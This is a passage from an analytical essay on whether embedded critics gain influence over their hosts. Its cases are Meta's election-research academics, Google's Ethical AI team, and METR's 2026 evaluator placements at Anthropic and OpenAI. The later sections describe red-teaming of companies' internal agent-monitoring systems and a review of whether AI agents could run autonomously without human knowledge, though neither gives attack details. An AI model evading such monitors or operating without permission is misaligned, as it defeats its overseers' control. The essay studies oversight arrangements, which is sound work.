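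The academics also never held the raw data on individual users. Researchers who work with social media companies often get access to such data by becoming temporary employees, but these academics refused to join the payroll. They could check Meta's code and watch its staff run analyses on a shared screen, but they could not work with the data on their own computers.

The academics therefore had to know what to ask for. One team asked for data on who was connected to whom, and Meta said no. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used network data. "Well, you told us no," an academic replied, in Wagner's retelling. The Meta researcher explained that another team on the project had a different kind of network data. Former employees had told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer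 anything. Wagner could not tell whether this was an example of that behavior or just a misunderstanding.

Ingram reports that, according to Wagner and several of the researchers, Meta provided virtually all the data they requested. This is compatible with the story about the network data, but it is only partly reassuring, because researchers can only request data they know exists.

Meta also influenced which papers came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments on users' feeds, which they told Wagner were probably the least likely to find large effects. The academics had good reasons to agree, because the experiments were quicker to analyze and easier to place in a leading journal. Another paper, which its lead author needed for a tenure case, broadly described the information circulating on Facebook and could have come first instead. Wagner found no proof that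 Meta was trying to get the reassuring results out first, though the order was consistent with that.

His final reservation was about who could take part. The study covered only the United States, and the academics already had ties to Social Science One, an earlier partnership between researchers and Facebook, so one could argue that Meta had vetted them. Refusing pay was also easier for professors at well-funded American universities than it would be for many experts elsewhere, so a rule against pay can narrow the choice of critics even as it protects their independence.

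### The dispute over the findings

The first four papers appeared in July 2023, two years later than planned. Three reported experiments that altered volunteers' feeds for three months. The changes had large effects on what people saw. For instance, removing reshared posts reduced the content volunteers saw from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 percent, but they also learned less of the news. None of the changes measurably affected political attitudes, including affective polarization (hostility toward the other political side).

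Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, presented the results as good news for the company. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, he wrote that the experiments added to evidence that key features of Meta's platforms "alone" do little to cause harmful polarization, though he acknowledged that the question was not fully settled. He also said that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence", and he quoted Wagner's summary of the results without mentioning Wagner's verdict on the project.

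Wagner and the editors of *Science* objected that the company was overstating the findings. Wagner pointed out that no serious critic thought social media alone had caused polarization, which existed long before Facebook. Meta complained about the journal's headline, "Wired to Split", and asked for a question mark at the end, but *Science* refused. Meta had also wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but held it back when Stroud and Tucker objected.

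The academics had been more cautious than Clegg. Stroud and Tucker said they did not know why attitudes had failed to change. Three months might be too short, or the platforms might already have had their effect over many years. When a fifth paper appeared in 2024, Meta again said the results showed little impact on attitudes. *The Politics of Social Media Research* (Hendrix and Barrett, 2024) quotes Matthew Gentzkow, a Stanford economist on the project, as saying that nobody could "roll back the clock" and look at a world without Facebook.

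The safeguards protected the papers but did not control how the company described them. Many news headlines were closer to Clegg's version than to Stroud and Tucker's. The arrangement was only partly co-optation, because Meta gained some reputational benefit from the academics' presence but they could still contradict the company in public, and did.

### The emergency changes to Facebook

A more technical criticism, made in September 2024, concerned a study by Andrew Guess of Princeton University and his colleagues. They had compared Facebook's usual feed, which an algorithm ranks, with a chronological one, and found that people with the algorithmic feed saw 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content. But during the experiment, which ran from September 24 to December 23, 2020, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud.

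Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024) that Guess's team did not report these changes. Using a different Facebook dataset, they estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent after the election. Guess's team may therefore have tested a version of the algorithm that showed unusually little news from untrustworthy sources.

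The drop began on November 3, 40 days into the experiment. If it had applied throughout, correcting for it would mean that the ordinary algorithm showed people only about 22 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. That figure is only a rough guide, because the drop started late and the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently.

I think the criticism weakens the finding about attitudes less, because the emergency changes probably widened the gap between what the two groups saw, and their attitudes still did not measurably diverge. Bagchi and colleagues are less confident, and warn that some of the other results might not replicate.

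Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which reposts a *Wall Street Journal* report, includes Meta's response that it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions at the time. Meta and its research partners both said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions. An editor at *Science* said no correction was warranted but that readers should have the context before another election. Guess and his colleagues had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results.

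If Meta did tell the academics about the changes, the academics share the blame for leaving them out. But the episode also exposed a gap in the safeguards, which required the researchers to register their plans in advance but did not require Meta to register changes to the platform. Bagchi and colleagues note that a company could exploit this by improving its algorithm whenever it knew that researchers were studying it. In this case Meta had another obvious motive, which was to contain misinformation about an election.

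### Munger's objection

The political scientist Kevin Munger doubts that even a perfectly independent version of the project would have taught us much. In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* (Munger, 2024), he regards the studies as the best social science yet done on social media, and takes their limits as a sign of how little such research can tell regulators.

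He made the case at greater length in an earlier essay, *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* Scientists normally check whether a result applies elsewhere by repeating the study. Nobody can repeat these experiments, because Meta is unlikely to agree and the platforms have changed. In 2021, for example, Instagram moved to a much more heavily algorithmic feed in response to competition from TikTok, so a study of the 2020 feed was already out of date when it was published in 2023.

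Munger also questions how the team decided what counted as a finding. In the fifth paper, the researchers paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election. Leaving Facebook appeared to reduce support for Donald Trump slightly, by 0.026 on the researchers' scale. On its own, this result would have passed the usual test of statistical significance (p = 0.015). After the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested, it narrowly missed the threshold they had registered (0.076, against a limit of 0.05). The rule is a sensible protection against cherry-picking, but it also meant that the researchers classed an effect that might matter in a close election as inconclusive.

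Munger concludes that governments should regulate platforms without waiting for researchers to establish the platforms' effects, since even the companies don't understand them. Munger seems right about the limits of a single study, but the argument is weaker as a case against giving researchers access, because a regulator would still want to know whether its rules had worked.

The project continued to produce papers, reaching six of a planned 16 or so by December 2024, according to Tech Policy Press. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, March 2026), another paper from the project, found that removing political ads had no detectable effect on polarization, turnout or how favorably people saw the candidates. According to an earlier version of the paper, Meta wrote the code that prepared the raw data, and the academics reviewed and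 approved it.

The project mainly influenced what the public knew. Wagner thought the slow publication made the first results unlikely to change the platforms before the 2024 election. The rule that kept results from Meta's executives also made such changes unlikely, because the executives couldn't act on findings they hadn't seen.

### Google's Ethical AI team

Google's critics, by contrast, were permanent employees who could choose a subject close to the center of the company's business, but they needed its approval to publish.

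Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. Gebru was known for research showing that facial recognition software made far more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with white men. In 2020 she wrote a paper with several Google colleagues and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, on the risks of large language models. These models learn to produce text by training on enormous quantities of writing, and Google's search engine relied on one.

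MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarizes the draft paper, in which Gebru and her coauthors questioned whether the company should be building very large models at all. They warned that training ever-larger models used a lot of energy and that nobody could properly check so much training text for racist and sexist language. They also thought the models could easily fool people and that the money might be better spent on other kinds of AI.

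Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces both sides' accounts. Gebru wrote to an internal mailing list that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had waited two months for their comments. Her manager's manager then called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract it. She could not learn who had objected, and her manager could only read her a confidential document of criticisms. She told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nobody in charge was accountable for acting on them.

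Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, replied that reviewers needed two weeks and had received the paper a day before its deadline. He said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru had then demanded, among other things, the names of everyone consulted, and said she would leave if her demands weren't met. Dean wrote, "We accept and respect her decision to resign."

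Gebru denied this. According to Information Age, she wrote on Twitter that she had only set "simple conditions" and promised to reply after her vacation. Both sides agree that she set conditions and said she might leave. But she expected to negotiate a date, and Google cut off her email account while she was away. Vice reported that her manager, Samy Bengio, knew of no resignation. It is fair to say that Google ended her employment.

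Dean's reasons for rejecting the paper are harder to accept. The draft had 128 references and mentioned some of the research on efficiency and bias, though it argued that these efforts were not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information, "never for the quality of the literature review". Gebru and Google were also in conflict over her accusation that the company mistreated Black employees, and her email to colleagues about this angered management.

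Google had begun to tighten its control over research before this dispute. Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) describes a policy that employees said began in June 2020. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing certain subjects, including bias in Google's own services. VOA Learning English's *Google Sought Greater Control over Research Writings* reports that officials asked researchers in at least three cases not to show the company's technology in a bad light.

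Google put Mitchell on leave in January 2021, after she criticized its treatment of Gebru, and fired her on February 19. The company told Axios in a statement that she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data (*Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021) reports that Mitchell said Gebru's firing had traumatized the team and that "we are being increasingly punished for that trauma". The two statements could both be true, since an employee can break a security rule and still be right that her employer wanted her gone.

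More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter protesting Gebru's departure, and the company made some concessions. According to CNN's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits*, Dean wrote that Google should have handled her departure "with more sensitivity". The company would grade executives partly on diversity goals, and Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) describes a new questionnaire to help scientists through the review process. Google also put Marian Croak, one of its few Black executives, in charge of a new center on responsible AI. These changes dealt with management and procedure, and none addressed the size of language models, which was the paper's subject.

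### How ethics staff gain or lose influence

Most disputes inside technology companies never become public. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff, about these disputes. Many of the more than 150 people they approached declined because of nondisclosure agreements or legal advice, so the sample may leave out some of the worst experiences. One co-author worked at Google Research.

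The interviewees seldom met open hostility. Product teams usually said they wanted to help, but the ethics staff had no authority to make them. One interviewee, Morgan, said that no vice president wanted to get in the way of somebody's product launch. Reviews shortly before a launch were especially likely to fail because the engineers had already trained the model.

Measurement was another obstacle. Companies judged teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, and it is hard to count a harm that did not happen. An intern called James was supposed to find evidence that his company would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down, but he never saw anyone find it. He also had three bosses in three months. Ethics staff relied on personal relationships, so they could lose allies they needed in each reorganization.

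The people who did gain influence worked around these problems. They got involved while a product was still an idea, found out which engineer the others listened to, and made their tools easy to use. One interviewee, Kate, rarely used the word "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. This approach is good for getting a model fixed but less useful when the model should not exist. Several interviewees recalled cases where the best solution was not to use AI at all.

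A few companies had gone further and required every team to assess a product's likely effects at the start. A committee then had to approve any "sensitive" use. The interviewees who had worked with such reviews mostly liked them. Without them, an individual had to decide whether to risk her career by challenging a launch. Several interviewees mentioned Gebru as a warning. A man called Dave had started the ethics work at one company, but left because he expected to end up as a whistleblower with no protection.

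Corporate ethics work has since become more established. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, employees often tested for bias only after a public scandal or because one person cared. More recent studies describe specialist jobs, regular testing, and documentation that counts toward some employees' performance targets. The threat of regulation has helped staff get money for this work.

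The same review found that more than 120 of the studies reported companies giving this work lower priority than other AI development. Teams were understaffed, and some jobs were insecure. Five of the review's nine authors worked at Microsoft, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the industry's failings. But most of the studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the studies are better evidence that ethics work has become routine than that it has changed what companies release. The review also counts studies instead of following teams, so it does not show how many teams companies have cut or closed.

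### Meta's terms and Google's terms

| | Meta's outside academics | Google's Ethical AI team |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | None from Meta, though it funded the study | Google salaries |
| Publication | Academic lead authors had the final say | Managers could reject a paper |
| Choice of question | Joint, within the designs and data Meta allowed | The team could choose, but sensitive topics required consultation |
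| Exit | The academics kept their university jobs | Google could dismiss the critics |

The academics in the Meta study were freer to publish than Gebru's team at Google, but they couldn't propose a different kind of Facebook, let alone ask whether the company should stop building something. Gebru and her colleagues did ask that about large language models, and Google tried to stop them from publishing the answer. The right to publish is less valuable if the host company can first exclude the questions it finds most threatening.

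Who paid the critics mattered most after a dispute had begun. Bender had tenure at a university when she wrote the paper with researchers at Google. She gave the draft to a reporter and discussed it under her own name, but asked the reporter not to name the Google researchers because she feared repercussions for them. Stroud and Tucker were similarly protected when they objected to Clegg's statement.

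However, the academics' outside employment gave them no right to come back. Hendrix and Barrett report that Meta had no plans to allow another round of election research in 2024. That August, Meta was also due to shut down CrowdTangle, which outsiders had used to see what was spreading on Facebook. Its replacement was open to fewer researchers.

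## Outside safety researchers inside AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI have given outsiders more access than Meta gave its academics. In 2026 both companies let outside safety researchers read internal documents, question staff and test systems the public cannot see.

Nearly all of these outsiders came from METR, a nonprofit that relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could still deny it access, even though it could not bankrupt it.

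METR does some of its work as a resident inside companies and some by studying material that companies send it. Companies also run fellowships, which resemble residencies but usually don't include the private access that residents get.

| Arrangement | Length and staff | Access | Control over publication | Residency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming at Anthropic, early 2026 | Three weeks, one person | Internal systems and staff | Anthropic got the full report, the public a summary | Yes |
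| METR's review of four developers, published May 2026 | One-month assessment window | Internal models and confidential information | Companies could redact their own information but not block the report | No |
| Red-teaming at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Three weeks, two people | Code, documents and staff | OpenAI got the full report, the public a summary | Yes |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Eleven weeks, equal to about 2.5 full-time staff | Internal data and staff | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | Yes |
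| METR team at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Ongoing, six people | Similar to the company's own risk staff | Anthropic can redact set categories but has no veto | Yes, though open-ended |
| Company fellowships | Several months | Mostly public models | Varies | Usually not |

### Three weeks at Anthropic and at OpenAI

David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise. METR (2026) reports that the company gave Rein substantial access and made staff available to answer his questions. He found weaknesses, and Anthropic fixed some of them.

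Anthropic received Rein's full 26-page report, but only some of his colleagues at METR saw even a redacted version. Rein could therefore know things about Anthropic that he could not tell METR.

From July 21 to August 11 he did similar work at OpenAI with Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that they had access to the company's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published a shorter account in October. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on July 21, not the changes OpenAI was already making.

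METR also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring system. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026), METR had not checked. The claim is plausible because OpenAI had good reason to fix them, but a second visit would provide better evidence.

These placements changed practice in a way that few of the ethicists in genomics or synthetic biology managed in several years. But the question they worked on suited the hosts, since both companies wanted effective monitoring. Neither exercise was meant to settle whether the companies should be running the agents at all.

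### Reviews without a desk

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation highly resistant to security and monitoring.

METR could read the raw reasoning text that the companies' internal models produce before they answer. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. The companies could remove their own confidential information, but they had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. Under some earlier agreements, it had needed their approval to publish.

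However, the review had a large gap because any company could withdraw without the public knowing, at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on safety or capabilities, although these might have put pressure on the worst performer.

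One reader of METR's summary commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The silent exit made this imbalance worse, because a company that leaves a secret review does not have to explain itself, as it would if the review were public.

Most of METR's other work on Anthropic has been reviewing the company's risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough to use. METR published five of these reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. For the March 2026 review, Anthropic shared five passages that it had removed from the public version of its report and answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). This access is useful, but a reviewer who reads a document and sends questions sees only what the company has already decided to write down.

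METR's May review of Anthropic's February risk report led to a revision. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the company's argument overlooked how much AI might speed up research before it could do all of the research itself. Because METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, it published two reviews, one of the original and one that anticipated the changes, and told readers to rely on the first.

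Publishing both versions was a sensible precaution. If METR had published only the second, the public could have thought Anthropic never made the mistakes it corrected. But the revision did not require the company to do anything differently with its models. METR agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk in question was very low.

In another case, METR staff did enter a company's offices, but not for long enough to count as residents. METR investigated a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice to look at more data after the first set proved inadequate. Rein had three weeks to find out what he needed to ask for, while an investigator with two days depends much more on the host to provide the right data.

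### The longer placement at Anthropic

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he supported the idea of independent evaluators with such access.

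METR had already started a longer project at Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, its staff studied whether the company's AI research was speeding up and how much of any change was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly 27 person-weeks, nine times as much as Rein's placement. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave them free tokens, which they used mostly to analyze the data.

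They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were quite uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

In October Anthropic announced a more permanent arrangement. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

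Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why a company might want outside researchers. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety because some of the information could help criminals or competitors. It can instead show the information to outsiders and let them publish their conclusions. The company therefore benefits partly from the outsiders' reputation for independence.

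Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is fairly independent financially, but its operational independence is more doubtful. METR cannot evaluate an unreleased model unless the developer provides it, and it uses developers' tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

### Fellowships

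Company fellowships let outside researchers work closely with a developer's staff, but usually without access to its confidential information. Anthropic pays its fellows a stipend and covers their computing costs for several months, while its researchers supervise them. The company has said in its calls for applicants that fellows will use outside resources, such as open-source models, on projects that fit its research priorities, and will aim to publish the results. OpenAI has offered its safety fellows similar support, without access to internal systems.

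Most of these fellows are therefore not AI safety residents. They may do valuable research, and they can publish it more freely because it contains fewer secrets. But a fellow who studies a public model learns little about how the company behaves. If she hopes to be hired afterward, she also has an incentive to please her supervisor that a METR employee doesn't have.

### What Anthropic removed in November

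Four days after Amodei's essay, the writer SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR cannot hold Anthropic to account. Gyges's reasons are that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic could revoke any authority it gave METR, and that the two organizations are too close. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of the companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

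METR's publications of November 5 provide a good test of this argument. One of them concerned Anthropic's August risk report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

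The public wording was literally consistent with that estimate, but a reader would have taken it to mean that Anthropic was safely below a factor of two, when the company privately thought it might have passed that level. METR said publicly that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

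This is strong evidence against co-optation. Only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed the difference, and METR chose to publicize it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the review, yet private wording that embarrassed the company became public.

The main finding was less clearly unwelcome. Anthropic was preparing to go public that month, and investors might have been pleased to hear that its models were improving twice as fast. METR's criticism of the risk report is the better test, because no company benefits from news that it understated a risk.

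METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the public learned much less about the evidence for the main finding. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still state its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

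The missing evidence matters because METR's conclusion involved a lot of judgment. Its main statistical estimate was that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks were growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress might have looked slower than it was, which would exaggerate the recent change, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR's staff disagreed about some of this, and outsiders can't work out who was right because they haven't seen the evidence.

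An older review shows that a company's formal rights over a publication are a poor guide to what it will remove. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. However, they had read only the internal risk report, whereas the staff who studied research speed had spent weeks with the company's data. That greater access let METR report more, but it also meant there was more that Anthropic might want removed.

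The terms announced in October limit redactions to categories agreed in advance, but Anthropic decides whether a given fact belongs in one. Some of its secrets would help competitors build powerful AI faster, which METR does not want. But a company could also use the category that covers such secrets to remove a fact that was merely embarrassing. A third party with access to the unredacted text could tell these cases apart, but the published terms do not provide for one.

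Anthropic changed its public position soon afterward. In an amended securities filing on November 10, it said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. The timing suggests that METR's work may have had some effect, but Anthropic did not concede METR's point about the July models and may already have been planning the statement.

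### What evaluators may say about their access

A less visible test of independence came up in mid-2026, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that blocked some requests, including some about AI research. An evaluator testing a model with such safeguards may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Safety researchers began asking online whether METR and similar groups had a version without them.

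A METR researcher replied that METR had disclosed what access it had only for models whose evaluations it had already published. Asked whether a contract prevented METR from saying more, the researcher said that some things could probably be shared but did not remember the exact policy. The researcher guessed that METR would eventually report any refusal of access that mattered, usually in its evaluation of the model, and would also tell the government if the refusal meant it could not rule out an imminent catastrophe. The researcher, who develops test methods, was giving a personal view and not stating METR's policy.

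Some participants defended a rule of neither confirming nor denying special access. They argued that if everyone knew METR had an unrestricted model, for example, other groups would ask the company for the same. Critics were unconvinced because a company can easily turn down a request, but they thought secrecy might be more reasonable for models with dangerous hacking abilities.

The critics had the better argument. Someone in the same discussion was able to say that Apollo Research, another safety group, did not have Fable without the strict safeguards on AI research. METR had also disclosed that, for an evaluation before release, OpenAI gave it GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluators should receive the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Outsiders can't check whether a company follows this provision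 if evaluators don't say which version they have.

The same METR researcher said that the organization is not very adversarial toward AI companies from day to day, and that it has some powers it does not use and has not asked for others. If so, better contracts would solve only part of the problem. An evaluator with the right to complain publicly about poor access may still decide that raising the problem privately with the company will achieve more. That may often be true, but when an evaluator stays silent, the public cannot tell whether it is being tactful or deferring to the company.

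METR's October and November reviews began with statements about redactions, and the October review also described the limits of its reviewers' access. For instance, they had been engaged before Anthropic's announcement and lacked the deeper access it described. These disclosures help readers judge a published review, but they are no help when a company refuses access and no review appears.

### How AI developers differ from the science programs

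The biggest disadvantage for AI safety residents is that they lack the backing of a public funder. In the British geoengineering test, the research council withheld money until the scientists had met a panel's conditions. METR's donors can pay its staff, but they can't withhold anything from Anthropic. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors act for a government, while METR works at the company's invitation. The observer Michael Wagner said the academics at Meta held their independence by permission, and METR's staff can likewise be frank only as long as Anthropic lets them in.

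A public funder can side against the critic, as the National Science Foundation did when it used its power over SynBERC to demand Paul Rabinow's replacement. METR's donors have no such power over Anthropic, but they also have no stake in keeping the company's research on schedule. The lack of a public funder therefore spares METR one source of pressure, but on balance leaves it much weaker as a critic.

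Anthropic has promised that by December 15, 2026, it will propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Alondra Nelson's proposed ethics program for AI would need similar support.

Commercial secrecy also weakens the critic, mainly by limiting what the public can learn. The genome program's grantees could study a largely public project and publish a book about it without asking its director. A resident at an AI company signs away much of that freedom to get access to material worth writing about. Other scientists also can't easily check her results. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said in October that reproducing a test may require a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and that evaluators' methods are too inconsistent to compare easily.

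Within the company, however, secrecy can give the resident some power, because even one sentence from one of the few outsiders who know what is happening has unusual influence. METR cast doubt on the August risk report with only a short statement, whereas a sociologist who criticized the genome project was one of many people with an opinion about it. Expelling a resident whom it has publicly praised would also hurt the company.

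A nonprofit that holds several competitors' secrets also has to protect them about as well as the companies do. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, one of which involved the theft of a key for using public models. It believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but a serious leak would give every developer a good reason to stop sharing.

The speed of AI development mostly works against residents too. Rein and Kaufman published their account of OpenAI's system ten weeks after they left, and it described the system as it had been three months before publication. METR's judgment on Anthropic's July models appeared in November, after METR had published a summary of its tests of a later release, Claude Opus 5.5. The ethics researchers in the hemochromatosis study, by contrast, had years to collect their evidence. If an AI resident takes a year to reach a careful conclusion about a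 model, that model may no longer be in use.

But a fast developer also makes the same kind of decision repeatedly. The HEIRS researchers could not redesign the study's first questionnaire for another trial a few months later. By contrast, METR could criticize Anthropic's survey in May and see by August whether the next risk report had improved. Speed can therefore help a critic who is allowed to return, though it makes a single short placement less valuable.

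AI safety residents have one clear advantage over embedded ethicists, which is that their hosts can use what they find. Ana Viseu's colleagues at Cornell fell silent when she suggested asking users which machines gave them trouble. Anthropic and OpenAI employees had a practical reason to read Rein's reports, and he had the technical training to present his findings in a form they could act on. METR (2026) expected his records of attacks on Anthropic's systems to also help the company improve its monitoring later. Free expert testing gives a company a reason to invite the tester back, and no ethicist in a genomics laboratory could assume that their host had such a reason.

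This advantage is greatest for problems that the company already wants to solve. An engineer can fix a weakness in a monitoring system, which makes the company's agents safer and easier to defend in the next risk report. Acting on a finding that the company should use those agents less, or postpone a more capable model, would cost it far more. None of the published terms require Anthropic or OpenAI to wait for a resident's approval before going ahead.

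## Which design features went with influence

Some critics got a project delayed, while others spent years inside a host without any known effect on an experiment. The table lists the terms of each case and the highest level of influence the critics reached. It gives public knowledge as that level only where the critics had no clearly documented effect on the host's work, since a critic can inform outsiders without changing anything inside the host.

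| Case | Who paid the critics | Who chose the questions | Did a decision wait on them? | Who controlled publication | Length of stay | Highest influence documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genome working group | The two genome agencies | The group, until its hosts set limits | No | The group at first, later partly the hosts | About 8 years | Agenda: studies of cystic fibrosis screening |
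| Genome ethics grants | A fixed share of the genome budget | Scholars, within broad topics | No | Scholars | Length of each grant | Practice: guidance on family studies |
| HEIRS | NIH contracts | Mainly NIH officials | No | The study team | About 6 years | Public knowledge: evidence for screening guidelines |
| GeneScreen | The center that ran the study | Ethicists and scientists jointly | No | The ethics researchers | 5 years | Practice, in a few instances |
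| SynBERC under Rabinow | NSF, through the center | The anthropologists | No | The anthropologists | 5 years | Public knowledge |
| SynBERC under Endy and Palmer | NSF, through the center, and outside funds | The team, with scientists and companies | No | The team | About 6 years | Unclear |
| British synthetic biology | Research councils, often through scientists' grants | Often the scientists | No | The social scientists, except in official reports | Several years | Practice, at one funder |
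| STIR laboratories | Mostly NSF, separately from the hosts | Visitor and researcher together | No | The visitors | 12 weeks | Practice, in 20 of 30 studies |
| Cornell | The facility | Mostly managers | No | Viseu, who waited 8 years | 3 years | Public knowledge |
| SPICE panel | Research councils | The councils and their adviser | Yes | The councils, though panelists wrote about it later | June 2011 to May 2012 | Decision: a delayed test |
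| Stanford review | The university | The panel | Yes | The organizers | Every grant round since 2020 | Decision: conditions on grants |
| Meta's academics | Their universities | Jointly, within Meta's limits | No | The academics | Since 2020 | Public knowledge |
| Google's Ethical AI team | Google | The team | No | Google | Until Google removed its leaders | Public knowledge |
| Three-week AI placements | Outside donors | METR and the host | No | The host got the full report, the public a summary | 3 weeks | Practice: repaired weaknesses |
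| METR's study of research speed | Outside donors | METR and Anthropic | No | METR, subject to redaction | 11 weeks | Public knowledge |

### Comparisons within a case

The table doesn't establish that short visits work better than long ones. Anthropic repaired weaknesses after a three-week placement, while Rabinow's five years at SynBERC led to no known change in the laboratory. But the two critics also differed in training, subject, host and decade, and any of these could explain the different outcomes.

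Comparisons within a single case rule out many other explanations for differences in influence. STIR's visitors had similar training and the same planned stay of 12 weeks, whether or not they used the decision protocol. The genome working group had the same funders and field before and after its hosts limited it. SynBERC replaced the head of its ethics team but kept its director and much the same science.

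These comparisons have flaws too, but they leave only two or three rival explanations to think through, which is easier than twenty. STIR's visitors decided for themselves how to use the protocol. By the time the genome working group lost its independence, it had a new director to deal with and had moved from cystic fibrosis to the much more contentious subject of race.

### Protected money and control of the questions

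Protected funding keeps critics at work. Dolan and colleagues report that in 2021, 24 years after the working group ended, the genome institute still gave ethics research just over 5 percent of its budget for outside grants, or about $23 million.

The group's collapse also shows that the money protected little beyond the grants. Within four years of Congress making the 5 percent a legal minimum, the group no longer existed, while the grants continued. One interviewee told Karabin and colleagues that this left the program with nothing "at the interface between the research and policy change".

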